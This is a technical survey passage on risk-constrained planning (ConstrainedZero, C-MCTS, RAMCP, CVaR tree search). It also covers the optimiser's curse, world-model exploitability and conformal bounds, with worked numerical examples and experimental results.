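The product covers the kind of failure that the cube rules miss, but unlike a check against those rules, it isn't a proof. Because the value functions were learned from the robot's past attempts, they can give unjustifiably high estimates for unfamiliar objects. Text2Motion therefore includes a test for situations unlike those in the training data. Agia also developed monitors that run while the robot carries out a plan. One compares successive action chunks, which overlap in time. If a policy's new prediction for the next second differs sharply from the one it made a moment earlier, the policy is probably failing. Such a monitor can detect a failure in a plan that passed every earlier check, but the alarm helps only if the robot can still stop in time.

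## Experiments with planners that obey a learned failure probability

Text2Motion uses learned estimates of success to rate a plan. A planner can also use a learned estimate as a filter, considering only actions whose estimated probability of failure is below a limit. ConstrainedZero, which Moss and colleagues built by adding a failure estimate to BetaZero, does this.

### A penalty or a limit

BetaZero handles safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each failure. Suppose a detour reduces the reward by 3 points and lowers the probability of failure from 4% to 1%. With a penalty of 50, the detour lowers the expected penalty by only 1.5 points, so the planner skips it. With a penalty of 200, it lowers the expected penalty by 6 points, so the planner takes it, but it would still skip an equally effective detour that reduced the reward by 10 points. The failure rate depends on how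 much reward the planner must give up for safety in each situation, so the designers can't calculate it from the penalty alone. They have to train the system, count its failures, adjust the penalty and train again.

A chance constraint sets the acceptable failure probability directly. In LightDark, Moss and colleagues compared ConstrainedZero under a 1% limit with BetaZero under penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero failed once in 100 episodes and achieved a better trade-off between return and safety than BetaZero did with any of the penalties.

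### How the network learns to predict failure

After each simulated training episode, the program goes back over the steps and labels each one e = 1 if a failure happened at that step or later, and e = 0 otherwise. From a summary of the belief at that step, the network predicts a failure probability p, and training minimises

−e · log p − (1 − e) · log(1 − p)

A prediction of 5% gives a loss of 3.0 if a failure follows and 0.05 if none does. If failures follow in 4 out of 100 episodes that pass through similar beliefs, the average loss is lowest when the network predicts 4%.

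The output therefore estimates how often the planner that ran the training episodes goes on to fail from the kinds of belief it reaches. A planner that chose actions differently from the same belief could be much safer or much more dangerous. Failures also become scarce in the training data as the planner improves, because 1,000 episodes that just meet a 1% limit contain only about ten. The network therefore has very few cases from which to learn the difference between a failure probability of 0.5% and one of 2%.

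During a search, the planner calculates the immediate failure probability p from the belief, as the share of possible states in which the action fails at once. The network supplies the probability p′ of failing later. The planner combines the two as

p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ is a discount between 0 and 1. It then carries the result back up the tree and averages it over simulations, just as it does with values. The average for action a in belief b is F(b,a).

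Without the discount, this is the formula for two independent failures. Failures in partially observed problems are often not independent, because they can have the same hidden cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an instrument is faulty, and a faulty instrument causes a failure both now and later. The true probability of at least one failure is 10%, but the formula gives 19%. If each failure instead had a 10% probability and the two never occurred together, the true probability would be 20%. Assuming independence can therefore overestimate risk by a lot, but can underestimate it by at most pp′, which is about 0.01 percentage points when both probabilities are near 1%.

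The discount is a greater safety concern because it always lowers the estimate. With δ = 0.95, a failure probability of 1.5% at a node ten steps down the tree counts as 0.9% at the root, so it passes a 1% limit. Moss and colleagues point out that a discount can represent a chance that the episode ends at each step. If the episode has no such chance of ending, the planner limits a quantity smaller than the failure probability that the designers specified.

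### A limit that can move during the search

ConstrainedZero applies the PUCT rule only to actions whose estimate F(b,a) is within the limit. This fails if the limit is so strict that no action passes, so the planner keeps an adjustable threshold Δ(b) at each node. The threshold starts at the target Δ₀, and every time the planner updates an action's failure estimate, it takes three steps:

1. If F(b,a) is above Δ(b), raise Δ(b) by η(1 − Δ₀). Otherwise, lower it by ηΔ₀.
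2. If Δ(b) is now below the smallest failure estimate at the node, raise it to that estimate. If it is above the largest, lower it to the largest.
3. Allow every action whose estimate is at most Δ₀ or Δ(b), whichever is larger.

The update in step 1 comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping the long-run error rate near a target. The *clipping* in step 2 ensures that at least one action remains, and step 3 prevents the applied limit from falling below the target.

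Moss and colleagues set the step size η to 0.00001 for their main results. In this worked example, the target is 1% and a node has three actions, A, B and C, with estimated failure probabilities of 3%, 5% and 40%.

| Update | Threshold after step 1 | Threshold after clipping | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner records A's estimate of 3% | 1.00099% | 3% | A |
| More simulations raise A's estimate to 6% | 3.00099% | 5% | B |
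| More simulations lower B's estimate to 0.8% | 4.99999% | 4.99999% | B |

At this step size, clipping accounts for nearly all of the change in the threshold. Step 1 alone would need about 1,010 updates to raise the threshold by one percentage point. If no action is within the threshold, clipping raises it just far enough to admit the action with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold hardly falls afterwards, because each decrease is only 0.00001 percentage points. In the last row of the table, B meets the 1% target, but the planner would still allow another action with an estimated risk of 4%.

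Raising the limit makes sense when every option is dangerous, since an aircraft on a collision course still has to act. But the planner also uses the raised limit when it chooses the action to carry out, so under a nominal limit of 1% the agent may take an action with an estimated risk of almost 5%, even if a safer action meets the 1% limit.

The step size η also requires some of the tuning that the constraint was meant to avoid. When Moss and colleagues tried larger values of η in LightDark, the threshold loosened faster, and the agent earned more reward but failed more often.

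### Three tasks

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated problems.

- In LightDark, the light is ten units from the origin. A correct stop still earns 100 points, but a wrong stop now counts as a failure instead of costing 100 points. The limit is 1%.
- In aircraft collision avoidance, modelled on a real warning system, an aircraft can climb or descend at 5 metres a second or hold its altitude. A failure is passing within 50 metres of the other aircraft's altitude when the two meet. The first alert and every reversal cost one point. The limit is 1%.
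- In carbon storage, the agent injects CO₂ into porous rock whose shape it knows only roughly. It can drill to observe the rock, change the injection rate or stop. Any leak is a failure, and the limit is 5%.

The table gives the share of 100 episodes that failed, followed by the average return. The returns don't include a penalty for failure.

| Version | LightDark | Aircraft | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
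| ConstrainedZero | 0.01 / 13.07 | 0.00 / −0.74 | 0.05 / 2.62 |
| Fixed limit, no adaptation | 0.66 / 27.47 | 0.03 / −1.00 | 0.69 / 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01 / 1.86 | 0.32 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 6.87 |
| Proposal network alone | 0.01 / 12.88 | 0.00 / −0.86 | 0.06 / 2.45 |
| One-step choice by value | 0.72 / 28.00 | 0.16 / −0.20 | 0.38 / 4.27 |
| One-step choice by failure estimate | 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.00 / −1.62 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

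The failure constraint depends heavily on the learned network. In the aircraft task, the version that searches without the network had a return of exactly zero, which means it never raised an alert. 32% of its encounters ended in failure. In carbon storage, every episode with this version ended in a leak. It still checked the constraint throughout, but it could not predict failures beyond the end of its short branches.

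A fixed limit leads to surprisingly many failures, given that it looks stricter than an adjustable one. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit takes no account of the outcomes of the planner's actions. The way they implement the constraint may offer a more specific explanation. The program multiplies an action's PUCT score by 1 if the action passes and by 0 if it doesn't. If no action passes, all the scores are zero, and the planner has no basis for preferring the least dangerous action. This could happen often early in training, when the failure estimates are still poor, and the network would then learn from those arbitrary choices. The aircraft result fits this explanation, because a return of −1.00 with no variation means that the agent gave exactly one alert in every encounter.

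Judging by the LightDark returns, the agent with the fixed limit was probably guessing where it was. Only a correct stop earns points, so its 34 successful episodes earned about 81 points each, compared with about 13 for each of ConstrainedZero's 99. If the discount factor was 0.9, the agent with the fixed limit stopped after about two steps in these episodes, and ConstrainedZero stopped after about nineteen, which is roughly the time needed to walk to the light and back.

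The proposal network alone came close to the full system in all three tasks. Adding the search clearly improved the return only in the aircraft task, by 0.12, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference. In the other two tasks, the differences were at most about one standard error. The network had learned to imitate searches that obeyed the constraint, so it mostly chose safe actions even though nothing checked them. It exceeded the limit only in carbon storage, by a single episode.

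### Choosing by the failure estimate alone

In the last row of the table, the agent looks one step ahead with five simulated observations per action and takes the action with the lowest failure estimate. This was safe in two tasks, but only because the agent accomplished very little. In carbon storage, it earned nothing, as would an agent that never injects CO₂. In LightDark, it failed in 80% of the episodes, more often than any other version, although avoiding failure was its only aim.

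Several causes are possible. The network learned from beliefs that the full planner reached, and an agent that chooses differently may soon reach beliefs unlike any in the training data, where the estimates could be badly wrong. The training labels may also be misleading for this agent, because they record what happened when the full planner continued from a belief. Moving away from the origin looks safe if the full planner would then have gone to the light and come back, but an agent that never makes that trip gets no benefit from it. Finally, five observations give a noisy estimate, and picking the lowest of several noisy estimates favours the ones that are too low.

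The average return of 0.05 implies that most correct stops, if there were more than one or two, came very late. That fits an agent that kept putting off the decision, but any of these causes could produce such behaviour. Separating them would require comparing the network's estimates with the actual failure rate in this agent's own episodes, a comparison Moss and colleagues don't report for any version of the system.

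In the full planner, the same network did much better, probably because the planner used its estimate only to exclude actions and chose among the rest by estimated value. The planner also seldom reached beliefs unlike those the network had learned from. Good results from the full planner therefore don't show that the failure estimate would be accurate with a different planner, a longer search or a changed reward.

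### What 100 episodes can establish

ConstrainedZero had no failures in 100 aircraft encounters, which the results table lists as 0.00 ± 0.00. The standard error is zero only because all 100 outcomes were the same. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of 100 encounters without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so at 95% confidence the test cannot exclude a failure rate of nearly 3%. More generally, by the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

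In LightDark, one failure in 100 matches the target, but the two-sided 95% interval for the true rate extends up to about 5.4%. In carbon storage, where the target was 5%, the interval for the five leaks runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. All three results are consistent with meeting the limit, and also with exceeding it by a factor of two or more. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would fail at most once in about a fifth of such tests.

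Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 episodes in a row without a failure. Even a planner that fails only once in 200 episodes would pass that test only 22% of the time, so a useful test needs more episodes. For a limit of one in a million, the rule of three requires about three million episodes. This is feasible in a fast simulator but not with real aircraft, and simulated episodes measure only the failure rate in the simulator.

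Small tests show large differences more reliably than slight ones. In LightDark, the fixed limit led to 66 failures instead of one, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. In the aircraft task, the difference was three failures against none. If the two versions were equally safe, all three failures would still come from the same version about a quarter of the time.

### Pruning the tree with a separately trained critic

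ConstrainedZero learns to predict failures in the same simulator that it uses for planning, so the network can learn the simulator's mistakes. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the designers have two simulators. The planner uses a fast, rough one, and a *safety critic* learns beforehand from a slow, accurate one. The critic is a group of neural networks that predict the future cost of an action.

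The limit in C-MCTS applies to average discounted cost instead of failure probability. In this version of RockSample, each rock measurement has a cost of 1, and the discounted total may not exceed 1. When the planner reaches a new node, it adds the cost already incurred on the simulated path to the critic's prediction and prunes any action whose total exceeds the limit.

For example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a measurement at step 5 adds a cost of 0.95⁵, or 0.77. At step 8, an action with a predicted future cost of 0.5 adds 0.95⁸ × 0.5, or 0.33. The total is about 1.1, so the planner prunes that action. An action with a predicted future cost of 0.2 brings the total to about 0.9 and stays in the tree.

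To train the critic, the program runs a tree search with a penalty on cost and adjusts the penalty until the average cost is just within the limit. It keeps the episodes from every penalty it tried, so the training data range from reckless to timid behaviour. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action, the planner takes that action in the accurate simulator, and the next round of training corrects the estimate. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that repeating this eventually removes the violations. The argument covers only actions that the planner tries during training, and it no longer applies once learning has stopped and the critic is in use.

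They compared C-MCTS with CC-MCP, an earlier planner that adjusts the penalty during each search. The figures are discounted rewards in RockSample.

| Task | C-MCTS, 1,024 simulations | CC-MCP, about 1,049,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 13.93 | 13.72 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11.0 | 9.83 |
| 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 7.14 | 5.26 |

C-MCTS earned more reward with about a thousandth of the simulations and had fewer violations. The comparison leaves out the time spent training the critic and running its networks during the search. Most of the reduction in simulations probably comes from not having to find the right penalty again at every decision.

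In a second experiment, the learned estimate is more reliable than the planner's simulations. An agent must cross a grid without entering unsafe squares, and in the top row a wind blows it downwards with a probability of 0.3. The planner's simulator leaves out the wind, while the critic's training simulator includes it with a probability of 0.25. CC-MCP relied on the planning simulator and sometimes took the route through the wind, which led to violations. C-MCTS always took the other route and had no violations in 100 episodes. Parthasarathy and colleagues designed the task to produce this mismatch, and including the wind in the training simulator required knowing about it beforehand.

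C-MCTS also exceeded its limit when the critic learned from searches with too short a planning horizon. The same happened when the training simulator greatly overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor, because the critic then relied too much on the sensor's readings.

Some violations came from how C-MCTS handles doubtful predictions. The critic's networks often give different predictions for situations unlike their training data. C-MCTS ignores a prediction, and so does not prune the action, when the standard deviation between the networks is above a threshold. When Parthasarathy and colleagues lowered this threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent became less safe. The planner ignored most of the critic's predictions, and the average cost rose above the limit. Pruning the doubtful actions would be more cautious, but it could leave the planner with no actions in an unfamiliar situation.

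### An adversary that shifts the belief

ConstrainedZero and C-MCTS each plan with a single model of how the world responds. In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) considered an agent with several possible models and a belief about which one is right. For example, a doctor may know how different types of patient respond to a treatment but not which type the current patient is. The doctor's initial belief may be wrong, and a plan that maximises the average reward can depend heavily on that belief.

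The RAMCP planner treats the problem as a game. An adversary changes the probabilities of the models to make the agent's plan look as bad as possible, and the agent looks for the plan that does best against these changes. The CVaR level limits how much the adversary can change the probabilities. At a level of 50%, the adversary can at most double the probability of any model.

Suppose model 1 has a probability of 0.6 and model 2 has 0.4, and the agent can choose between two plans:

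| Plan | Reward in model 1 | Reward in model 2 | Average under the belief | Average after the adversary's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Steady | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Both plans do worse in model 2, so the adversary raises that model's probability to 0.8. The steady plan then has the higher average, and RAMCP chooses it.

In larger problems, the worst model depends on the plan, so the adversary and the agent take turns. The adversary solves a small optimisation problem to find the most harmful probabilities, and the agent then updates its search tree. The program keeps a running average of each side's choices. Sharma and colleagues proved that these averages lead to an optimal plan for a version of RAMCP that recalculates every value in the tree each round. A faster version, which updates the values gradually, has no such proof but reached similar results on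 a small test problem.

In a simulated treatment task, a patient's health ranged from 0 (death) to 19 and started at 3. There were three treatments and 15 possible response profiles. Planning for the average reward earned the most when the initial belief was right, but its results got worse quickly as the true distribution of patients moved away from that belief. At a CVaR level of 20%, the results depended much less on the belief but were worse when it was right. A level of 60% reduced the reward only slightly and still improved robustness.

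RAMCP can only protect against wrong probabilities for the models on its list. If a patient responds in a way that none of the fifteen models describes, changing their probabilities will not help. The planner also tries every action at every node, which is easy with three treatments and four steps but impossible with the charger's 1,125 stops. For the charger problem, it would need a proposal network, and then neither the agent nor the adversary would consider plans the network left out.

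### Tail risk in tree search

Some recent planners use CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, inside the search tree instead of a failure probability. An ordinary search tree stores only an average value for each action, which is not enough to calculate CVaR. The planners in *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) store a distribution of outcomes for each action. CATSO counts outcomes on a fixed number of grid points, while PATSO keeps a list of the values it has seen and merges the closest ones when the list is full.

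To choose an action, both planners randomly draw a distribution that is plausible given the outcomes so far, calculate its CVaR, and add a bonus for actions with few visits. Trinh and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, apart from errors caused by the grid or the merging. Those errors can be serious because calculating CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes can magnify an error in the stored distribution up to 20 times.

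The proof is about a *nested* CVaR, which takes the worst cases at each step and then the worst cases of those. Suppose each of two steps independently causes a loss of 1 with a probability of 20%. The average total loss in the worst 20% of runs is 1.2. The nested CVaR is 2 because it counts the bad outcome at both steps, and it becomes more pessimistic as plans get longer.

The table shows the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs, compared with UCT, which maximises the average reward.

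| Task | Worst share considered | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 25% | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving | 5% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Shortcut along a cliff | 5% | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting | 25% | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 25% | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

In driving, CATSO had no fewer catastrophes than UCT, and its average return in the worst 5% of runs was almost the same. CATSO's estimate of the value at the root had an error of 1.4, compared with 5.1 for PATSO. PATSO made safer choices despite its worse estimate, so the accuracy of a risk estimate at the root does not reliably indicate how safe the chosen action is.

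UCT is also a weak baseline, because it isn't designed to avoid bad outcomes. In the treasure task, the safe choice earns 2 points, while the risky one earns 500 with a probability of 40% and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO therefore give up about 192 points on average to avoid a possible loss of 10. Few people would make that choice, but it follows directly from maximising the CVaR.

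A constraint on CVaR avoids this problem, since the planner can maximise the average reward as long as the worst cases stay within a limit. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, built two planners with this constraint. CVaR-MCTS subtracts a penalty for estimated tail cost, and raises the penalty during the search whenever the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. W-MCTS also adds a safety margin to the estimate, proportional to 1/√N after N visits to a state, so a margin of 0.2 after 25 visits falls to 0.1 after 100. W-MCTS therefore penalises actions with uncertain costs, whereas C-MCTS leaves them in the tree.

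Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many visits are enough for a guarantee. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, once every node has at least

4 · ln(2/δ) / (t² · ε²)

visits, where t is the share of worst outcomes and δ now stands for the permitted chance of error. For the worst 10%, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 148,000 visits per node. For the worst 1%, it is a hundred times as many. Tao and Wang's charging planner has 2,048 simulated stops for its entire tree, so a planner with a budget like that cannot get such a guarantee from its own simulations and has to take its estimate of tail risk from somewhere else, such as a trained network.

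## Mathematical results on optimising an estimated risk

A network whose risk estimates are right on average over all plans usually underestimates the risk of the plan with the lowest estimate.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each fail 5% of the time. A network estimates each plan's failure probability with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate averages about 2.5%, or about 1.8% if there are 1,000 plans. The planner carries out the plan with the lowest estimate, and that plan still fails 5% of the time.

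*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. The errors for a fixed plan cancel out over many decisions, but a planner that picks the lowest estimated risk favours plans whose error happens to be negative. The gap between estimate and truth grows with the number of options. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) puts it at 0.56 standard deviations with two equally good options and 1.74 with 15.

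The example is extreme because the plans are equally risky, so the search achieves nothing. The curse weakens when the true differences between options are large compared with the estimation errors. Smith and Winkler calculated this effect for three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose errors have a standard deviation of one.

| Spacing of true values | Average gap between estimate and truth | Chance of choosing the best option |
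|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The table uses the corrected figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a consultant pointed out an error in their original simulation. The original simulation gave a gap of 0.22 at a spacing of one, less than half the correct value.

Rare, large errors can do more harm than noise. Suppose 999 plans each fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and a network estimates their risks exactly, but it estimates a 0% risk for one other plan that fails half the time. Its average error across the 1,000 plans is 0.05 percentage points, so it would do very well in a test on random plans, but a planner that minimises estimated risk would always choose the plan that fails half the time.

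Vilkkumaa and Liesiö measured the curse in 5,610 road contracts in California, where the transport department usually hires the lowest bidder. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion, and the department eventually paid $2.77 billion more. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 24% of the overrun to a general tendency to bid too low, and the rest to selection. This split depends on their assumption that the spread of the bids resembles the spread of the true costs, since nobody knows what the losing bidders' projects would have cost.

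They also found that data on the chosen options alone give the wrong diagnosis of what caused the shortfall. In one simulation, a general bias caused 44% of the total shortfall, but a standard analysis of the chosen options attributed all of it to that bias. Engineers who compare a planner's estimates with the results of the plans it carried out could make the same mistake. If they then added a constant to every estimate to correct the bias, the planner would still choose the same plans.

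### Correlated errors and shrinkage

Estimates from one network seldom have independent errors. If the errors in the first example have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 3.7% instead of 2.5%, because the part of the error that differs between plans has a standard deviation of only half a point. The shared part doesn't affect which plan is chosen, but if it is minus one point, it lowers all 100 estimates by a point, and comparing the plans can't reveal this.

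Errors that only some plans share are more dangerous. Suppose 90 plans cross familiar ground and fail 5% of the time, while 10 cross a muddy corner and fail 8% of the time. The network's estimates average 5% for the first group and 4% for the second. With the same one-point noise in each estimate, the planner chooses a plan through the mud about half the time, although only a tenth of the plans go that way.

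The standard correction shrinks each estimate towards a prior average, by the same factor that Oren and colleagues apply to the advantages of actions. If true failure rates vary around an average μ with variance τ², and the estimates have error variance σ², the corrected estimate for a plan with estimate v is

μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (v − μ)

for normal distributions. If true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one point and the errors are equally large, the factor is ½. The lowest of 100 raw estimates then averages 1.5%. The formula corrects this to 3.2%, and the chosen plan really does fail 3.2% of the time on average. The search has found a safer plan than most, though not nearly as safe as the raw estimate suggests. If all plans truly fail 5% of the time, τ² is zero and every corrected estimate is 5%.

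Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that choosing by such corrected estimates removes the average disappointment, whatever the shapes of the distributions, provided the prior and the description of the errors are right. The correction changes the reported risk, but it can change the ranking, and therefore the choice, only when the errors have different variances. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, distinguishes finding the best option from estimating its value, and shows that the best correction depends on which is the aim. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of data, lets the amount of shrinkage vary from one experiment to the next.

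Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on the Bayesian correction, objected that it is often unclear which prior to use. This is a serious problem for a planner, because its past results cover only the kinds of plan it has already tried. Suppose a new kind of plan fails 20% of the time, but the network estimates 2%. With a prior average of 5% and a factor of ½, the corrected estimate is 3.5%, still far too low.

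### When a model reverses the true order

A planner's estimates can also be wrong without any random noise, because its world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by reversed preferences. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

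J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real world and T′ is the planner's model, the planner would replace the truly better policy with the worse one.

The paper's first theorem covers the set of all non-stationary policies, which may choose differently at different times. If neither model gives every policy the same value, and the two models rank the policies differently, then a strict reversal exists. Ties in a model's ranking don't prevent this, because mixing policies can turn a tie into a reversal. The proof uses the fact that a policy that follows one course with probability λ and another otherwise has the weighted average of their values. In this example, the charger can follow courses A, B or C, and the numbers are counts of surviving sensors.

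| Policy | True average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 178 |
| B | 175 | 178 |
| C | 190 | 188 |
| B with probability 90%, C with 10% | 176.5 | 179 |

The model ranks A, B and C correctly, except that it ties A and B. But it predicts that the mixture will save more sensors than A, when the mixture actually saves 3.5 fewer.

The paper extends the result to policies that don't change over time, and even to those within any fixed distance of the best one. Here the proof considers small changes to a policy. Unless the predicted value and the true value always rise together, some small change raises one and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair.

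Skalse and colleagues defined *reward hacking* in the same way in 2022, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. Their impossibility result is similar, but they also showed that, apart from degenerate cases, a finite set of policies always allows an imperfect reward function that never reverses the true order. For instance, the imperfect function may only tie some policies that the true reward separates. No such guarantee holds for transition models.

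The paper proves this with a two-state task and three policies. Whatever the transition model, one policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and the third falls in between. All models therefore rank the three policies identically, so no model of this task can rank them imperfectly without reversals. The example is harmless in practice because no model could cause a planner to misrank these policies. When a planner compares a short list of proposals, the general theory does not determine whether its model reverses the order of any of them.

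A planner also won't necessarily act on a reversed pair. In the table, the planner would choose C, which is also best in reality, so the reversal between A and the mixture does no harm. Other reversals may involve tiny differences in value or policies that the planner never considers. Only experiments can show how often a search finds adversarial plans, which are plans that the model predicts will succeed but that fail when carried out.

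### The safe horizon

Small reversals matter less than large ones, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, each by a margin of more than ε. The limit on such reversals comes from the *simulation lemma*, a result by Kearns and Singh (2002) that Lobel and Parr later sharpened.

For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and is also the largest possible total reward. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event at the next step, over all states and actions. The sharpened lemma states that the two models' values for the same policy differ by at most

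B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The second term is the total reward from a run that earns 1 per step and has probability δ of stopping at each step. In the worst case, one model predicts that the rewards continue and the other predicts that they stop.

If the models disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction, their differences on the two policies add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the *safe horizon*

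H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1, the reward from one perfect step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one with δ = 0.01% has a safe horizon of 101. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a δ one hundredth as large. If the charger's 74 decisions count as an effective horizon of 74, δ must be at most about 0.07% to limit reversals to 5% of the largest possible reward.

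This requirement is especially demanding because δ measures the model's worst error in any state. If the model is accurate everywhere except for one action in one state, where it is wrong by 30 percentage points, δ is 30% and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is under three steps. Testing average accuracy doesn't measure δ, and testing every state is usually impossible.

The bound is exact for the worst possible pair of models, but often much too large for others. The paper computed the largest reversal in small examples with h = 10. It was 4.35 for a pair with δ = 0.64, where the bound was 8.52, and 0.66 for a pair with δ = 0.81, where the bound was 8.79. The less accurate model produced the smaller reversals, so δ is not a good measure of how misleading a model is in practice. The theorems assume finitely many states and full observation, and do not yet cover planning with beliefs.

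### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses a predictor's past errors to bound a new outcome. Suppose a network has predicted the number of dead sensors for 99 earlier plans, and we subtract each prediction from the actual number and sort the differences. If the 95th smallest difference is 6, the actual number for the next plan will be at most 6 more than predicted, with probability at least 95%.

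The guarantee relies on the new plan being *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning all orderings of the 100 plans are equally likely. The new plan's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and 95 of those ranks are within the bound. As *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) explains, this requires no assumption about the distribution of the data. The network doesn't have to be accurate either, though the bound will be loose if it isn't.

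The 95% guarantee is an average over plans, so a bound can meet it by always holding for the easiest 90% of plans and holding only half the time for the hardest 10%. Exchangeability fails when a planner picks the new plan because its predicted loss is low, unless the planner chose the 99 earlier plans in the same way.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced *adaptive conformal inference*, which does not assume exchangeability. After each outcome, the method makes the next bound more cautious if the last one failed, and slightly less cautious if it held. They proved that, for any sequence of data, the share of bounds that fail over T outcomes differs from the target by at most about 1/(ηT), where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, this limits the difference to about ten percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and one point after 10,000.

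This guarantee covers the long-run average but not any single decision, so it helps little when one failure ends the run. It also requires observed outcomes. Moss and colleagues update ConstrainedZero's threshold from estimated failure probabilities, so the guarantee does not apply to their planner.

### Bounds that survive selection

Suppose a planner has 100 equally risky plans and calculates an upper bound on each plan's risk that holds with probability 95%. If the bounds are independent, the probability that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Because the plans are equally risky, the lowest bound is too low whenever any bound is, so a planner that chooses the plan with the lowest bound has a 99.4% chance of relying on a bound that is too low. The problem is smaller if the true risks differ widely, but the 95% probability still doesn't apply to the chosen plan.

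*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) describes the same problem for a user who computes several valid prediction sets and keeps the smallest. The simplest fix is the *union bound*, which divides the permitted error among the plans. To have all 100 bounds hold with probability 95%, the planner gives each a 0.05% chance of failing. This works even if the errors are correlated. The table shows the safety margin the planner must add to each estimate when errors are normally distributed, and the minimum number of past cases it needs to calculate a bound with conformal prediction.

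| Plans compared | Permitted error per plan | Margin, in standard deviations | Past cases for a conformal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 1,999 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 19,999 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.0000000035% | 6.5 | 28 billion |

In the first example, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 2.5%. Adding 1.64 points gives 4.1%, which is still below the true 5%, while adding 3.29 gives 5.8%. The margin grows slowly with the number of plans, but it is valid only if the errors are normal far out in the tail, where there are hardly any data to check this. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption, but the number of past cases it requires grows in proportion to the number of plans. The last row covers all the charger's three-stop plans. A search that generates new plans as it runs, such as the cross-entropy method, may need a bound that covers every plan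 it could have generated.

*Data splitting* removes the need to count the plans, because the planner chooses a plan with one part of the data and calculates the bound with another part that did not influence the choice. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) applies this to a decision-maker who sets the level of caution after seeing the estimated trade-off between missed outcomes and regret. It shows that the original guarantee can fail after such a choice and that data splitting restores it.

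A tree search could do something similar by simulating its chosen plan again with new random numbers. This would remove the effect of luck in the first simulations but not the model's errors, because both sets come from the same model. A learned risk estimate is even harder to check this way, since the network gives the same output for the same input. The new data have to come from the real world or from a source with different errors. If the planner rejects a plan after this check and tries the next one, it is again selecting plans by their estimated risk.

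*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* uses a third method, *stability*. If the choice hardly depends on the particular data, the guarantee for each set also holds for the chosen set, in a weaker form. This method suits a choice among a few predictors better than a search for the most extreme estimate.

### Limiting harm through the proposal network

A planner can also limit harm without relying on the risk estimate at all. Let p be the probability that a plan drawn from the proposal network fails if the planner simply carries it out. If the planner draws N plans and chooses one by any rule, the chosen plan can fail only if at least one of the N would fail. This gives

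Pr(chosen plan fails) ≤ N · p

With p = 0.1% and 32 draws, the limit is 3.2%, even if the score the planner uses is completely wrong. With 1,000 draws, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. The planner's protection against a misleading score therefore depends on keeping the number of draws small.

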